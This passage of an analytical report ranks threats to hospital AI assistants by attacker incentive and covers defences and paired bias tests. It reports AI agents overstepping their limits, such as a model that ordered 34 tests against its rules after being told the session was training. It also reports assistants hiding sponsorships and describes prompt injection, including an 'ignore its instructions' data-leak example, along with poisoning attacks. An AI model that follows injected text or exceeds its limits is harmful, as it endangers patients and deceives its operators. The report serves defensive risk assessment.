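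Chen and colleagues kept only attacks that had already succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.1, so their success rates don't estimate how often a random attempt would work. The rates may also understate the risk to newer models, since an attacker would tune the text to whichever model the hospital uses. Still, in one agent framework, the overall medical success rate fell from 48.2 percent for GPT-5.2 to 19.1 percent for GPT-5.5. In another, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 16.6 percent. Developers have since released stronger models that these tests don't cover.

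Allergies are the exception, and an attack is hardly necessary there. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in two-thirds of cases when a user plainly asked it to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic. This is a serious safety problem, but it matters little to a threat model based on financial incentives.

The fake policy requires control over a tool's description, which only the tool's supplier or the staff who install it have. Suppose a diagnostic laboratory supplies the software that agents use to order its tests. The laboratory writes the description that agents read and earns money on every order. Of all these experiments, this one probably has the closest match between motive and access. But the laboratory could more safely increase orders by making a large bundle of tests the default on its order form.

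Chen and colleagues also tested users who attack their own agent. After one user described a session as a training exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 ordered 34 tests, although its instructions forbade ordering ten or more. A doctor who earns a fee per test could order that many without an agent, but one who used an agent could later give the excuse that the software recommended them.

### Fraud rings, extortionists, rivals and states

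Outside criminals have more obvious uses for AI than changing a hospital's model. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes fraud rings that use AI to fabricate evidence. In a 2025 national enforcement action, the Justice Department brought charges over schemes involving $1.17 billion in false telemedicine and genetic testing claims. Foreign participants had used AI to fake recordings of Medicare patients giving consent. The total doesn't separate schemes that used AI from those that didn't.

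In August 2025 the department announced what Amador Medina and colleagues call its first enforcement action over healthcare fraud that used AI. Troy Health, a Medicare Advantage insurer, had used an AI platform to enroll more than 300 people in a single day without their knowledge. The company didn't need to poison the platform, because it already did what the company wanted. At the 2026 average payment of $16,242 per member, 300 members would bring in about $4.9 million a year, before the cost of their care.

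A fraud ring mainly needs real identities and believable paperwork. The 2024 breach at Change Healthcare, a company that processes claims, exposed data on 192.7 million people, and the Stanford researchers had ChatGPT fill in a standard Medicare claim form with invented data. Some of the growth rates in their article, such as a 700 percent rise in deepfake fraud, come from security vendors, who sell protection against it. The court cases are better evidence, and they suggest that a ring would attack an AI system mainly when an insurer's fraud detector blocked its claims, and that it would then change the claims rather than corrupt the detector.

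Extortionists have little reason to change an AI system's output while they can lock a hospital's records. The health sector reported 458 ransomware incidents in 2024. A hidden instruction could still help someone steal patient data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured system to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV.

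A criminal could also try to extort a hospital by falsely claiming to have poisoned its model, though this is speculation. The bluff would cost almost nothing to try, and the hospital would have trouble disproving it because a poisoned model can pass the usual benchmarks.

In theory, rival companies have a motive to sabotage each other's products, but the best-known dispute between medical AI companies involved accusations of corporate espionage and of impersonating doctors. OpenEvidence sued its competitor Doximity in summer 2025, Doximity sued back, and the companies settled in October 2026, as Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. The settlement left the accusations unproven, but espionage would fit the incentives better than sabotage. A company that learns how a rival's product works can improve its own, whereas doctors who receive bad answers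 from one assistant may stop trusting all of them.

States have the patience and technical skill for poisoning, and foreign courts can rarely punish them, but Amador Medina and colleagues report other kinds of state activity. North Korean hackers used ransomware against American hospitals, and the payments helped fund nuclear weapons. An Iranian group gave criminals access to healthcare networks, Chinese groups stole vaccine research, and Russian intelligence spied on drug companies. They add that such groups could use AI to develop billing fraud, but they cite no case of it. Hospitals have good reason to fear states, mainly because of attacks on their networks.

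### What poisoning would earn

Poisoning looks attractive on two terms of the gain test, cost and the chance of detection. It costs little, and detection seems unlikely because a false web page looks like any other bad web page and nobody can easily trace a model's answer back to it.

Even a small chance of detection can make poisoning unprofitable. In an invented example, a drug maker spends $50,000 on false documents that have a 5 percent chance of surviving a developer's filters and later training. If they survive, they bring in 1,000 patients worth $3,000 each. The expected gain is 0.05 × 1,000 × $3,000, or $150,000, which leaves $100,000 after costs. If discovery would cost the company $100 million, the scheme loses money once the chance of detection exceeds one in a thousand. The same $50,000 spent on truthful but one-sided articles would break even with a 1.7 percent chance of bringing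 in the same number of patients, and the company could publish them under its own name.

Delay also makes poisoning less attractive. Planted text has no effect until a developer collects it, trains a model and releases it, which could take a year or more. By then the drug may have new competitors, and the manager who approved the plan may have left. The delay also helps defenders, who, as Souly and colleagues note, can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned text.

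Poisoning a shared model may also benefit competitors. Suppose 100 hospitals use one vendor's coding model, and one of them plants notes in the model's training data so that it suggests acute respiratory failure too readily. If each hospital collects an extra $300,000, the one that planted the notes gets 1 percent of the $30 million but carries all of the legal risk. It would get the same $300,000 immediately by lowering the evidence threshold in its own copy, without causing a suspicious jump at the 99 other hospitals.

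These drawbacks mostly disappear when a vendor poisons its own model. It can fine-tune the model right away, choose which answers to change, and keep all of the sponsor's money. In a threat model, this belongs with Practice Fusion's alert, because in both cases a sponsor pays a vendor to change its own product.

These drawbacks also matter less to someone who isn't after money. An activist who wants fewer people to accept vaccines doesn't mind waiting or sharing the result, and may already be publishing the necessary text for human readers.

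Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) take the threat more seriously in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*. They constructed eight attack scenarios from published experiments and estimated that routine monitoring would take months or years to detect the attacks, if it detected them at all. In one scenario, a group spends $50,000 to $200,000 on fake patients who recite scripted histories to doctors. AI scribes record the stories, and the false charts later train other models. Privacy law would make the pattern hard to investigate. But the group can't control which models learn from the charts, and it is hard to name anyone who would recover $200,000 from the attack.

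Another of their scenarios does better on the gain test. An insider gives false feedback to an AI agent that schedules operating rooms, so that the agent favors certain providers. A surgeon who did this could get better slots within weeks and would be the only one to benefit. The stakes are small compared with a drug launch, and informally asking the scheduling office for better slots might work as well.

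Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are hypothetical. None of the studies and reports cited here on poisoning, fraud or hidden instructions describes a confirmed case of anyone poisoning a deployed clinical model for profit. Most of them are laboratory experiments rather than searches for incidents, so the lack of a case in them is limited evidence that it hasn't happened. A company that tried it would probably leave a budget, a sales forecast and some emails, as Purdue and Practice Fusion did. An individual who posted a few hundred web pages might leave nothing that investigators could connect to a change in a model's answers.

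## Ranking the threats: a worked example for one hospital

A hospital can't guard against poisoned data, paid vendors and its own billing office at once, so it needs to compare these threats on one scale. This example uses an invented hospital with 500 doctors and 20,000 inpatient stays a year. The hospital has bought an AI assistant that drafts notes, suggests billing codes, answers treatment questions from retrieved literature and writes prior authorization requests.

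The table lists six ways someone could profit by steering the assistant or the decisions that depend on it. All sums are for one year at this hospital, and a dagger (†) marks an assumption. The other figures come from real cases, scaled to the hospital's size.

| Threat | What the actor controls | Gain | Cost | Chance of detection × penalty | Patients affected | How easily it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
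| Vendor paid by a sponsor | The product's design | $44,000 | $5,000 | 5%† × $136,000 | 14 start a riskier drug | The alert is easy to remove, but addiction can last |
| Hospital's own revenue settings | The assistant's configuration | $1,335,000† | $267,000 | 5%† × $2 million† | 445† get a false diagnosis in their chart | The setting is easy to change, but copies of the chart stay wrong |
| Insurer's threshold | The insurer's own software | $907,000† | $150,000† | No real penalty | 113† miss care they needed | Late treatment may not repair the damage |
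| Drug maker's published text | Part of the retrieval source | $57,000† | Under $200† | None, since it is lawful | 19† get a different suitable drug | The doctor can switch back |
| Hidden instructions in incoming documents | Part of the input | $30,000† | $10,000† | 20%† × $1 million† | 100† have an unneeded test | The text can be deleted, but the test has been done |
| Outsider poisoning training data | Web pages a developer may collect | $800† | $300† | 1%† × $515,000† | 5† get an unsuitable drug | The developer may have to retrain the model |

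### Where the numbers come from

The vendor's row uses scaled-down figures from Practice Fusion's opioid alert. This hospital's 500 doctors would be about 0.5 percent of the 97,000 providers in the U.S. Department of Justice's account. That share comes to 14 of the extra patients the company forecast, $44,000 of the lower of its revenue forecasts, $5,000 of Purdue's fee, and $136,000 of the $26.4 million fine and forfeiture. The row treats vendor and sponsor as one actor. If the forecast covered the program's full two-year term, the yearly gain would be half as large.

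The estimate for the hospital's own settings starts from the insurers' study of coding intensity, in which Wennberg and colleagues found that the share of complex stays rose by 13.1 percentage points at the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals and by 4.2 points elsewhere. The example assumes that a looser evidence threshold moves this hospital from the slower group to the faster one, and that half of its stays fall in payment groups with several severity levels. The hospital would then bill 890 more stays as complex. At $1,500 each, roughly what a minor complication adds to a pneumonia stay, it would gain $1,335,000. The example also assumes that half of the added diagnoses are false, and sets the penalty at three times the revenue from the false ones. One vendor of coding software advertises a return of five to one, which implies a cost of $267,000, though the true cost could be higher because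 this is a marketing claim.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports an average of 1.7 requests per member, so 6,000 members would generate about 10,000 requests. Denial rates varied by insurer. Elevance and Centene each received about three requests per member, but Elevance denied 4.2 percent of them and Centene 12.3 percent. Denials per member also depend on the number of requests. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and Humana 5.8 percent, but Humana received more than twice as many requests per member, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

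The example assumes that a stricter threshold adds five percentage points to the denial rate, or 500 more denials worth $2,000 each. At 2024 appeal rates, the insurer keeps 91 percent of that money. It also has to review about 3,300 more requests at $45 each. If a quarter of the denials that stand are wrong, 113 patients miss care they needed.

The drug maker's row relies more on guesswork. At the average pace of OpenEvidence's users, 500 doctors would ask roughly 19,000 treatment questions a year. If the drug maker's product is an option in a tenth of them, and its articles change one in a hundred of those prescriptions, that gives 19 patients, worth $3,000 each by Practice Fusion's estimate. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that Reddit users already worry about "algorithmic nudging" by sponsors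 and about weak studies behind OpenEvidence's answers, but their concern doesn't help to estimate how often such manipulation happens.

In the hidden-instructions case, an outside laboratory plants text in 1,000 reports and gains an extra $300 test from one in ten. Cost-raising attacks also worked best in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, so raising costs is a more realistic goal than causing a wrong diagnosis. Detection is more likely here because the planted text stays in the patient's record. The poisoning row covers this hospital's share of the earlier hypothetical scheme, in which a drug maker spent $50,000 on false documents in the hope of gaining 1,000 new patients.

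### Two rankings

Net gain is the gain minus the cost and the expected penalty. Expected harm is the number of patients the manipulation would seriously harm, multiplied by the chance that it happens in a given year. Serious harm means death, lasting injury or addiction.

The example assumes serious harm to one in ten patients who start the riskier or unsuitable drug, one in 20 who miss needed care, one in 200 who have an unneeded test, one in 500 who get a different suitable drug, and one in 1,000 with a false diagnosis. No study measured these shares. The probability of each manipulation is also an assumption.

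| Threat | Net gain | Rank by gain | Chance it happens | Serious harms if it does | Expected serious harms a year | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own revenue settings | $968,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Insurer's threshold | $757,000 | 2 | 50% | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Drug maker's published text | $57,000 | 3 | 90% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 4 |
| Vendor paid by a sponsor | $32,000 | 4 | 10% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 3 |
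| Outsider poisoning training data | −$5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 6 |
| Hidden instructions in incoming documents | −$180,000 | 6 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 5 |

The hospital's own settings earn the most, but they mainly change bills. A false diagnosis can mislead a later doctor, though this probably happens rarely. The insurer's threshold earns slightly less but does far more harm, because every dollar it saves comes from a treatment that somebody did not get.

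The drug maker and the sponsored vendor swap places for a similar reason. The drug maker's published text moves patients between suitable drugs, which costs someone money but seldom injures anyone. The vendor's sponsored alert affects fewer patients but puts them on a drug that can addict or kill them. Hidden instructions and poisoning both lose money for the attacker, so their order in the gain ranking means little.

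When two threats have similar expected harm, the hospital can rank them by how reversible the harm is. The expected harm from the hospital's own settings (0.22) is not much higher than that from the sponsored vendor (0.14), and the assumptions are too rough to separate them. Correcting a setting stops most of the damage, but an addiction continues after the alert that led to it is gone, so the hospital could reasonably look at its vendor's sponsors first.

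The gain ranking also understates some motives because it counts only this hospital's share, while a sponsor bases its decision on the national total. On the same assumptions, the opioid alert would net about $6.2 million across all 97,000 providers, more than six times what this hospital could earn from its own settings. The local figures help the hospital decide what to guard, but they are a poor guide to how hard a national company will try.

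### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows the effects of halving every chance of detection at once. It also shows the effects of multiplying the gain by ten for one threat at a time, and of multiplying the number of patients affected by ten in the same way.

| Threat | Rank by gain | Detection halved | Own gain tenfold | Rank by harm | Ten times as many patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
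| Hospital's own revenue settings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Insurer's threshold | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug maker's published text | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Vendor paid by a sponsor | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Outsider poisoning training data | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Hidden instructions in incoming documents | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Halving the chance of detection does not change the ranking by gain, because the most profitable threats carry either no real penalty or an expected penalty that is small compared with the gain. Auditors would have to catch the hospital's loose threshold more than half the time to make it unprofitable. Weaker detection might also let a hidden manipulation last longer, but doubling the harm from the threats that depend on secrecy would not change the ranking by harm.

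Making the gain ten times larger has the largest effect on hidden instructions, which go from a loss of $180,000 to a profit of $90,000. The gain could be that large if the laboratory sold a $3,000 genetic test instead of a $300 blood test. The hospital should therefore worry more about documents from companies that sell something expensive. Poisoning becomes barely profitable and stays in fifth place.

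The insurer would overtake the hospital at the top of the gain ranking if the average denied request were worth $2,500 instead of $2,000. The insurer's lead in the harm ranking is more secure, because the hospital's settings would rank as more harmful only if fewer than one in 250 wrongly refused patients suffered serious harm.

The vendor's result depends heavily on the penalty assumed. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a total of $145 million, and this hospital's share would be about $750,000. With that penalty and a 5 percent chance of detection, the sponsored alert would barely break even, though the $145 million also covers other deals.

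### Attack trees start from the system

Another way to rank threats is to start from what an attacker might do to a system and how each step could succeed. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies this method to a healthcare assistant much like this hospital's. It draws an attack tree for each of three goals, which are interfering with medical care, leaking patient records, and cutting off access to the system. An attack tree is a diagram with the goal at the top and the steps leading to it underneath. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all be in place. Poisoning a model, for example, requires access to the training data, a planned retraining and weak filtering.

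They published detailed scores for interference with medical care. Each risk was rated from 1 to 5 for likelihood, based on the easiest path to it, and for impact. Multiplying the two ratings gave 20 for a missed critical illness, 16 for corrupted medication advice, 12 for an unauthorized procedure and 9 for mixing up two patients' information. Prompt injection, which includes hidden instructions, was the easiest path to the top two risks, with a likelihood of 4.

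In the invented hospital, hidden instructions ranked last by the attacker's gain. The attack trees give a different ranking because they base likelihood on the knowledge and technical skill an attack takes, without counting anyone's profit or expected punishment. The lowest likelihood, "Rare", covers attacks that need insider access, yet a billing manager has that access every working day. Nagaraja and Bahsi raise the score for some paths when an insider has the right permissions, such as an engineer who can fine-tune the model, but only to reflect the insider's ability to carry out the attack. Their attacker may also want to hurt patients, in which case the laboratory's profit would be irrelevant.

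Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, replaced the likelihood scale with a standard formula for rating software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. It considers whether an attacker can work remotely, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether another person has to do something. An attack path is only as easy as its hardest stage, so

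*ease of the path = the lower of (ease of getting in, ease of carrying out the attack)*

Thirteen of the 15 attack branches scored 7.5 out of 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of the modeled attacks are remote and simple and need no privileges, and that they gave each goal the same impact. The scores therefore don't help much in choosing between threats. Logging and audits also leave a score unchanged, because they don't make any individual attack harder to carry out. Under the gain test, however, an audit can deter an attack that remains technically easy if the penalty is large enough.

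The trees are much better at showing where to put defenses. Nagaraja and Bahsi identified five ways to get control of what reaches the model, including stolen passwords and infected computers. Blocking one lowered the score for prompt injection only from 7.5 to 6.5, because the attacker could use another. Hardening all five lowered it to 5.3, while cheaper filters on the prompts alone lowered it to 5.9. Requiring human approval for risky actions in addition to hardening all five did not lower the score further. The gain ranking can't show where to put defenses, because it treats hidden instructions as one threat regardless of how they get in.

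The trees also cover stolen records and outages, which the six-row table leaves out because neither requires changing an output. A hospital could combine the methods by using the incentive table to choose the goals at the top of the trees. One goal might be "lower the evidence threshold for a costly diagnosis", with branches that include a manager editing the setting and a vendor changing the default in an update.

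### Errors that distort the ranking

A hospital that ranked threats by the number of published papers would put altered images near the top, even though this assistant doesn't read images. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) criticize threat models for clinical AI for relying mainly on laboratory demonstrations. The researchers instead used 1,214 records of real attackers' techniques from 2017 to 2024.

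Records of real attacks have gaps too. Attackers' early scouting leaves few traces, so few reports describe it, and Rahi and colleagues warn defenders not to mistake the lack of reports for safety. Their 44 sources of attack are all hacking groups, malware families and hacking campaigns, so a hospital's billing office would not be among them. Records of fraud have a similar gap, since prosecutors discovered Practice Fusion's alert almost by chance.

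Leaving out the system's owner is a common error, and sometimes the method requires it. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), the source of their attack trees, Nagaraja and Bahsi drew boundaries around groups of components that trust one another and generally excluded everything inside a boundary from direct analysis. They left the poisoning of training data to contracts with the model's supplier. This is sensible when the aim is to keep intruders out, but in the invented hospital it would remove the threat with the largest gain.

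*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors and loyalties in AI models, has a broader list of attackers: nation states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems. Its insiders act out of ideology or grievance, or because a foreign power recruited them. The list doesn't include owners, vendors or sponsors who simply want more revenue.

If we counted only illegal acts, the table would omit the insurer's threshold, the drug maker's articles, and half of the hospital's gain from its settings. These include the most harmful threat. We also often don't know whether an act is illegal. The American Hospital Association says that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. Some of the heavier coding may be legitimate, but the government loses the money whether or not it is.

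Ranking threats by expected harm can obscure rare disasters. Suppose a saboteur corrupts the assistant's advice about a common blood thinner, so that 1,000 of the hospital's patients get a dangerous dose in a year and 50 suffer serious harm. Nobody has the data to tell whether the chance of this is one in 1,000 a year or one in 100. At one in 1,000, the expected harm is 0.05 patients a year, below that of the sponsored alert. At one in 100, it is 0.5, and the sabotage would rank second.

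Past cases of ordinary hacking give some reason not to rely on the ranking alone. The 2024 breach at Change Healthcare cost $2.4 billion, and in five longer campaigns that Rahi and colleagues examined, attackers stayed active for an average of 517 days. In our example, a saboteur who went unnoticed for that long would seriously harm about 70 people. The hospital should therefore keep a separate list of threats whose worst case it could not accept, and protect against them wherever they rank.

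### Whether past fraud can predict new adversaries

A method based on old fraud cases may miss whoever attacks AI systems next. Rahi and colleagues argue, however, that hospitals face "the same adversary operating against a larger attack surface". They cite 33 links between ordinary hacking techniques and attacks on AI, published by MITRE, which catalogs both, and they inferred the links for the remaining 300 techniques themselves. This is decent evidence that existing hackers could reach clinical AI with the skills they have, but it doesn't cover people who have never hacked anything, and the records end in 2024.

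The incentive method can identify adversaries unlike any seen before, because the analyst lists suspects by asking who gets paid when an output changes. Past cases are used to estimate the rough size of gains and penalties. Before Medicare's WISeR program began, for example, no technology company had a record of denying care to traditional Medicare patients for a share of the savings. Anyone who read the program's payment rules could still have added those companies to a threat model before they reviewed any requests.

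The objection holds for adversaries who don't want money. The saboteur has no gain to enter in the table, and neither does the misaligned AI in *AI Integrity*, which pursues goals that emerged during its training. Fines wouldn't deter either of them in the way the gain test assumes. Both adversaries belong on the list of unacceptable worst cases, where the attack trees are the better tool.

Falling costs are harder to handle because they can make a known attack profitable without any new adversary. The hospital should redo the table when it gives the assistant a new power, such as ordering tests without a doctor's approval, when a payment rule changes, or when its vendor finds a new source of revenue.

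## Choosing defenses and testing for steering

The two most profitable threats in the invented hospital come from its own billing managers and the insurer's staff, who already have working passwords. The hospital should start by recording and reviewing changes to its own settings, because this is cheap and covers the most profitable threat. Next, it should ask its vendor who else pays the vendor. It can also count the insurer's denials by service and month and appeal more of them, though it can't install anything in the insurer's software. After that, it should add defenses against planted text.

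Nagaraja and Bahsi use a rough scale from 1 to 4 to compare controls by engineering effort, new infrastructure, daily upkeep and inconvenience to users. At level 1, a single engineer changes a setting and users notice nothing. A level 4 control is an organization-wide program that may need new hardware. Limiting which tools an assistant can call is level 1 or 2, while authenticating every connection between services is level 3. The levels in this table are estimates on the same scale.

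| Control | Whom it mainly stops | Cost level | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and review configuration changes | The hospital's managers, and vendors that change defaults | 1–2 | Change staff targets instead of settings |
| Separate those who set thresholds from those paid on the savings | Insurers, their contractors and billing departments | 3 | Set a budget that only a strict threshold can meet |
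| Keep sponsors out of design | Vendors paid by drug makers | 1, plus the vendor's lost income | Pay for a "study" instead |
| Check the provenance of retrieval sources | Outsiders who plant web pages | 2 | Publish in a respected journal |
| Treat incoming documents as data | Laboratories and clinics that send documents | 2–3 | Persuade without giving a command |
| Filter training data | Outsiders and contractors who supply data | 3 | Plant a few plausible records |
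| Hash images at capture | Anyone who alters a stored image | 4 | Alter what the camera sees |

### Controls on owners and vendors

A useful log records the old setting, the new one, who asked for the change and how much revenue they expected from it. It should cover standing instructions, menus and defaults as well as thresholds, including any that a vendor changes in an update. Someone outside the billing department then checks what happened after each change. Suppose suggestions of acute respiratory failure rose from 20 to 35 per 1,000 charts after a manager lowered the threshold. The reviewer would give charts from a sample of the added cases to a clinician who doesn't know what the diagnosis pays.

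There is little direct evidence that such logs reduce upcoding, and deterrence alone may not be enough. In the ranking example, doubling the chance of detection from 5 to 10 percent would reduce the hospital's $968,000 net gain by only $100,000. The reviewer therefore needs the authority to reverse a change, because reversing it removes the gain.

To keep the people who set thresholds from sharing in the savings, an insurer could assign the job to clinicians whose pay doesn't depend on how much they deny. A hospital could do the same with its coding thresholds and pay its software vendor a flat fee instead of a share of added revenue. This requires new contracts and reporting lines, so it costs more than keeping a log. The evidence for it is indirect. Geruso and Layton found more intense coding where insurers and doctors belonged to the same organization, which suggests that it matters who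 shares in the money, but they didn't test the effect of separating the roles.

A hospital's contract could keep sponsors out of design by barring drug and device makers from choosing the guidelines behind an alert, writing its text or deciding when it appears. It could also bar the vendor from reporting prescribing results to those companies. Purdue wanted to know whether Practice Fusion's alert was working, and a sponsor that can't find out has less reason to pay. Medical journals already have a milder rule. EBSCO notes that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises against selling advertisements meant to appear beside articles on the same product.

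In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) measured how much a sponsor can gain from a few words in a system's standing instructions. They told 12 models to act as travel assistants for a site that had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. The user could fly with a sponsor for $1,200 to $1,500 or with another airline on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models did so 53 percent of the time.

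When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, these rates fell to 1 percent and zero. A doctor could make the same request at no cost, although drugs are harder to compare than flights. The table could still leave out a competitor or include only columns where the sponsor's product does well.

Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, would require vendors to separate sponsorship from answers only after repeated evidence that money affects the answers. They found no study showing that a health chatbot in actual use favors its owner's or sponsors' products. Waiting for such evidence is a defensible standard for a regulator. A hospital choosing between two vendors can ask for a contract clause requiring the separation without waiting, since Practice Fusion has already sold this kind of influence and the clause costs the hospital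 little.

### Controls on text, data and images

A provenance check records who published each document in a retrieval source, when they published it, and who paid for the research. The system can then reject a page from an unknown website. It would accept a drug maker's truthful article in a good journal, but it could show the doctor the article's funding source. There is little evidence yet on how much these checks reduce steering, but they make steering easier to investigate, because outsiders can follow an answer's citations and links but can't inspect what a model learned in training.

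An assistant that treats incoming documents as data doesn't follow instructions in a referral letter or laboratory report. For example, one model with no other tools could extract the test results and pass only those to a second model that can order tests. A doctor would still approve anything expensive. To resist persuasive notes that contain no commands, the system would also need something like the defense by Sakib and colleagues. That defense worked better on exam questions than on free-text advice, and a false test result would still get through all of these protections.

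Whoever trains the model has to filter the training data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes must do this itself, while one that buys a finished product can only ask how the vendor does it. According to Abtahi and colleagues, ordinary quality checks filter poorly because they test for wrong labels and technical faults, and planted records may have neither. In one of their hypothetical cases, 50 hospitals pool a million images, and one hospital includes 250 poisoned ones. The poisoned images make up 1.25 percent of that hospital's contribution but only 0.025 percent of the pool, so it makes sense to check each contributor's data separately.

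Because a poisoned model can pass the usual accuracy tests, Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models and sending cases to a person when the models disagree. This could catch poisoning that affects only one model, but it would miss poisoning in a source they all used. The hospital would also have to pay for several models.

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one pixel of an image produces a different hash. A scanner could store the hash as soon as it takes a picture, and an insurer could recompute it from the file it receives. If the two differ, the file has changed. Finlayson and colleagues suggested this in 2018. They also suggested having a third party process the raw images, much as federal rules standardize the handling of laboratory samples. They expected that getting the whole healthcare system to adopt common standards would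 be an immense challenge.

Hashing reliably detects that a file has changed, but not why. Compressing an image for storage also changes its hash, so the insurer would need the original. Hashing can't detect manipulation that happens before the picture is taken. For example, a doctor could attach a computed patch to the camera lens, and the camera would store a valid hash of the manipulated picture.

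The hypothetical hospital's assistant doesn't read images, so hashing isn't a priority there. Drug trials are a better place to start using it, because a trial uses relatively few scanners and the company running it may gain or lose a lot of money depending on the results.

### When robustness training is worth it

Much of the research on altered images aims to make models harder to fool. In robustness training, developers alter training examples the way an attacker would and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. Robustness training doesn't stop an insurer from raising its approval threshold, because the insurer can do that without fooling the model. A vendor paid by a drug maker trains its own model, so it could make the drug maker's preferred answers more robust too.

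Training a classifier to resist manipulation can also reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs, as Finlayson and colleagues warned in 2018. If a classifier reads 100,000 unaltered photographs a year and the training lowers its accuracy by one percentage point, it would make 1,000 more mistakes a year. The training is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than 1,000 equally harmful manipulations a year. Methods have changed since 2018, but a buyer should still ask how many mistakes the training adds and how many manipulations it prevents.

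Robustness training should be a high priority when an outsider supplies the input, payment follows automatically from the output, and simpler frauds no longer work. These conditions could come to apply to the imagined insurer that approves skin surgery from photographs, or to an insurer with an automated fraud detector like the one Pang and Li's program fooled.

### A paired test

A paired test can show whether a model favors anyone, which a log of its settings doesn't. The tester gives the system the same case twice, changing one detail that should make no difference.

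A tester can check for brand preference by describing two products with the same active ingredient and price, then swapping their names. To check for a sponsor's influence, the tester can add or remove the sponsor's material. For a medical coding tool, the tester can change the payer. The same chart should lead to the same suggested diagnoses whether or not the patient's insurer earns more from them. The payer test is less suitable for drug recommendations, which can legitimately differ because insurers cover different drugs.

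*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) offers a good template for testing. The researchers gave a model three versions of each case (alone, with an expert's opinion, and with poor advice) and ran each version 20 times. A second model then counted how many of the clinician's suggestions appeared in the answers. The researchers checked the second model on 500 items. It found 99 percent of the diagnoses that had been repeated, and 95 percent of those it marked as repeated actually were.

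The number of answers needed depends on the size of the shift. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the tester needs roughly

*answers per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that favor the product in each version. For the rise from 35 to 47.6 percent in the *Lancet Digital Health* experiment, the formula gives about 235 answers per version. A shift of three points, from 35 to 38 percent, takes about 4,000.

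A three-percentage-point shift may still be worth detecting. In the ranking example, one drug was an option in about 1,900 of the hospital's treatment questions a year. If doctors followed the answers, the shift would move 57 prescriptions a year, worth $171,000 to the drug maker at $3,000 each.

The number of answers a test needs also depends on the starting share. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 35,055 chatbot answers about mental health, found that the most frequently recommended drug option appeared in 21 to 91 percent of answers, depending on the case, with a median of 60 percent. Detecting a three-point rise takes about 3,000 answers per version if the starting share is 21 percent, 4,100 if it is 60 percent and 1,200 if it is 91 percent. A short trial run to find the usual share would therefore save money.

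The formula assumes the answers are independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same case, then 20 runs contain no more information than one, so the tester should use many different cases. Using the same cases in both versions can reduce the number needed. Lee and colleagues matched each conversation containing hidden instructions with one that had none, and compared them with McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose two answers differ. Suppose a sponsor's material switches 15 percent of answers to its drug and 2.4 percent away from it. The net shift is again 12.6 points, but about 85 pairs would be enough to detect it.

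Testing many products creates false alarms. At the 5 percent significance level, a hospital that tests 20 drugs should expect about one of them to look favored even if the assistant is unbiased. The hospital can divide the significance level by 20, which raises the number of answers needed from 235 to about 450, or repeat the test on any drug that looks suspicious.

### How a test can go wrong

When Maier and colleagues repeated an earlier study of sponsored flights, three mistakes in their first attempt changed the results by tens of percentage points. The sponsored flight's share came out at 4.7 percent, when the earlier study implied about 65 percent. They had limited the judge's output so tightly that it used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict. Their program also didn't read the field where some models put their answers.

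The third mistake was to show the judge the models' private reasoning. The reasoning often contained the word "sponsoring", copied from the instructions, and the judge counted this as telling the user about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original study, which made the models appear open about their sponsors.

The tester can guard against such mistakes by reading a sample of answers by hand and by planting a known bias in a copy of the assistant, such as an instruction to favor one drug. If the test can't detect the planted bias, it can't show that the real assistant is unbiased.

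Wójcik and colleagues argue that testers should examine the whole product, including its buttons, links and defaults. Two chatbots might both advise a patient to see a doctor, but one might list several clinics and the other show a booking button for its owner's clinic. Testers who looked only at the text of the advice would score them the same. The researchers cite an audit in which appropriate advice appeared with links to illegal online pharmacies.

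They also recommend that independent clinicians decide which options are reasonable before anyone sees the answers, and that the scorers not know which products the owner profits from. Otherwise a tester who expects bias could decide afterwards that an omitted drug should have been on the list.

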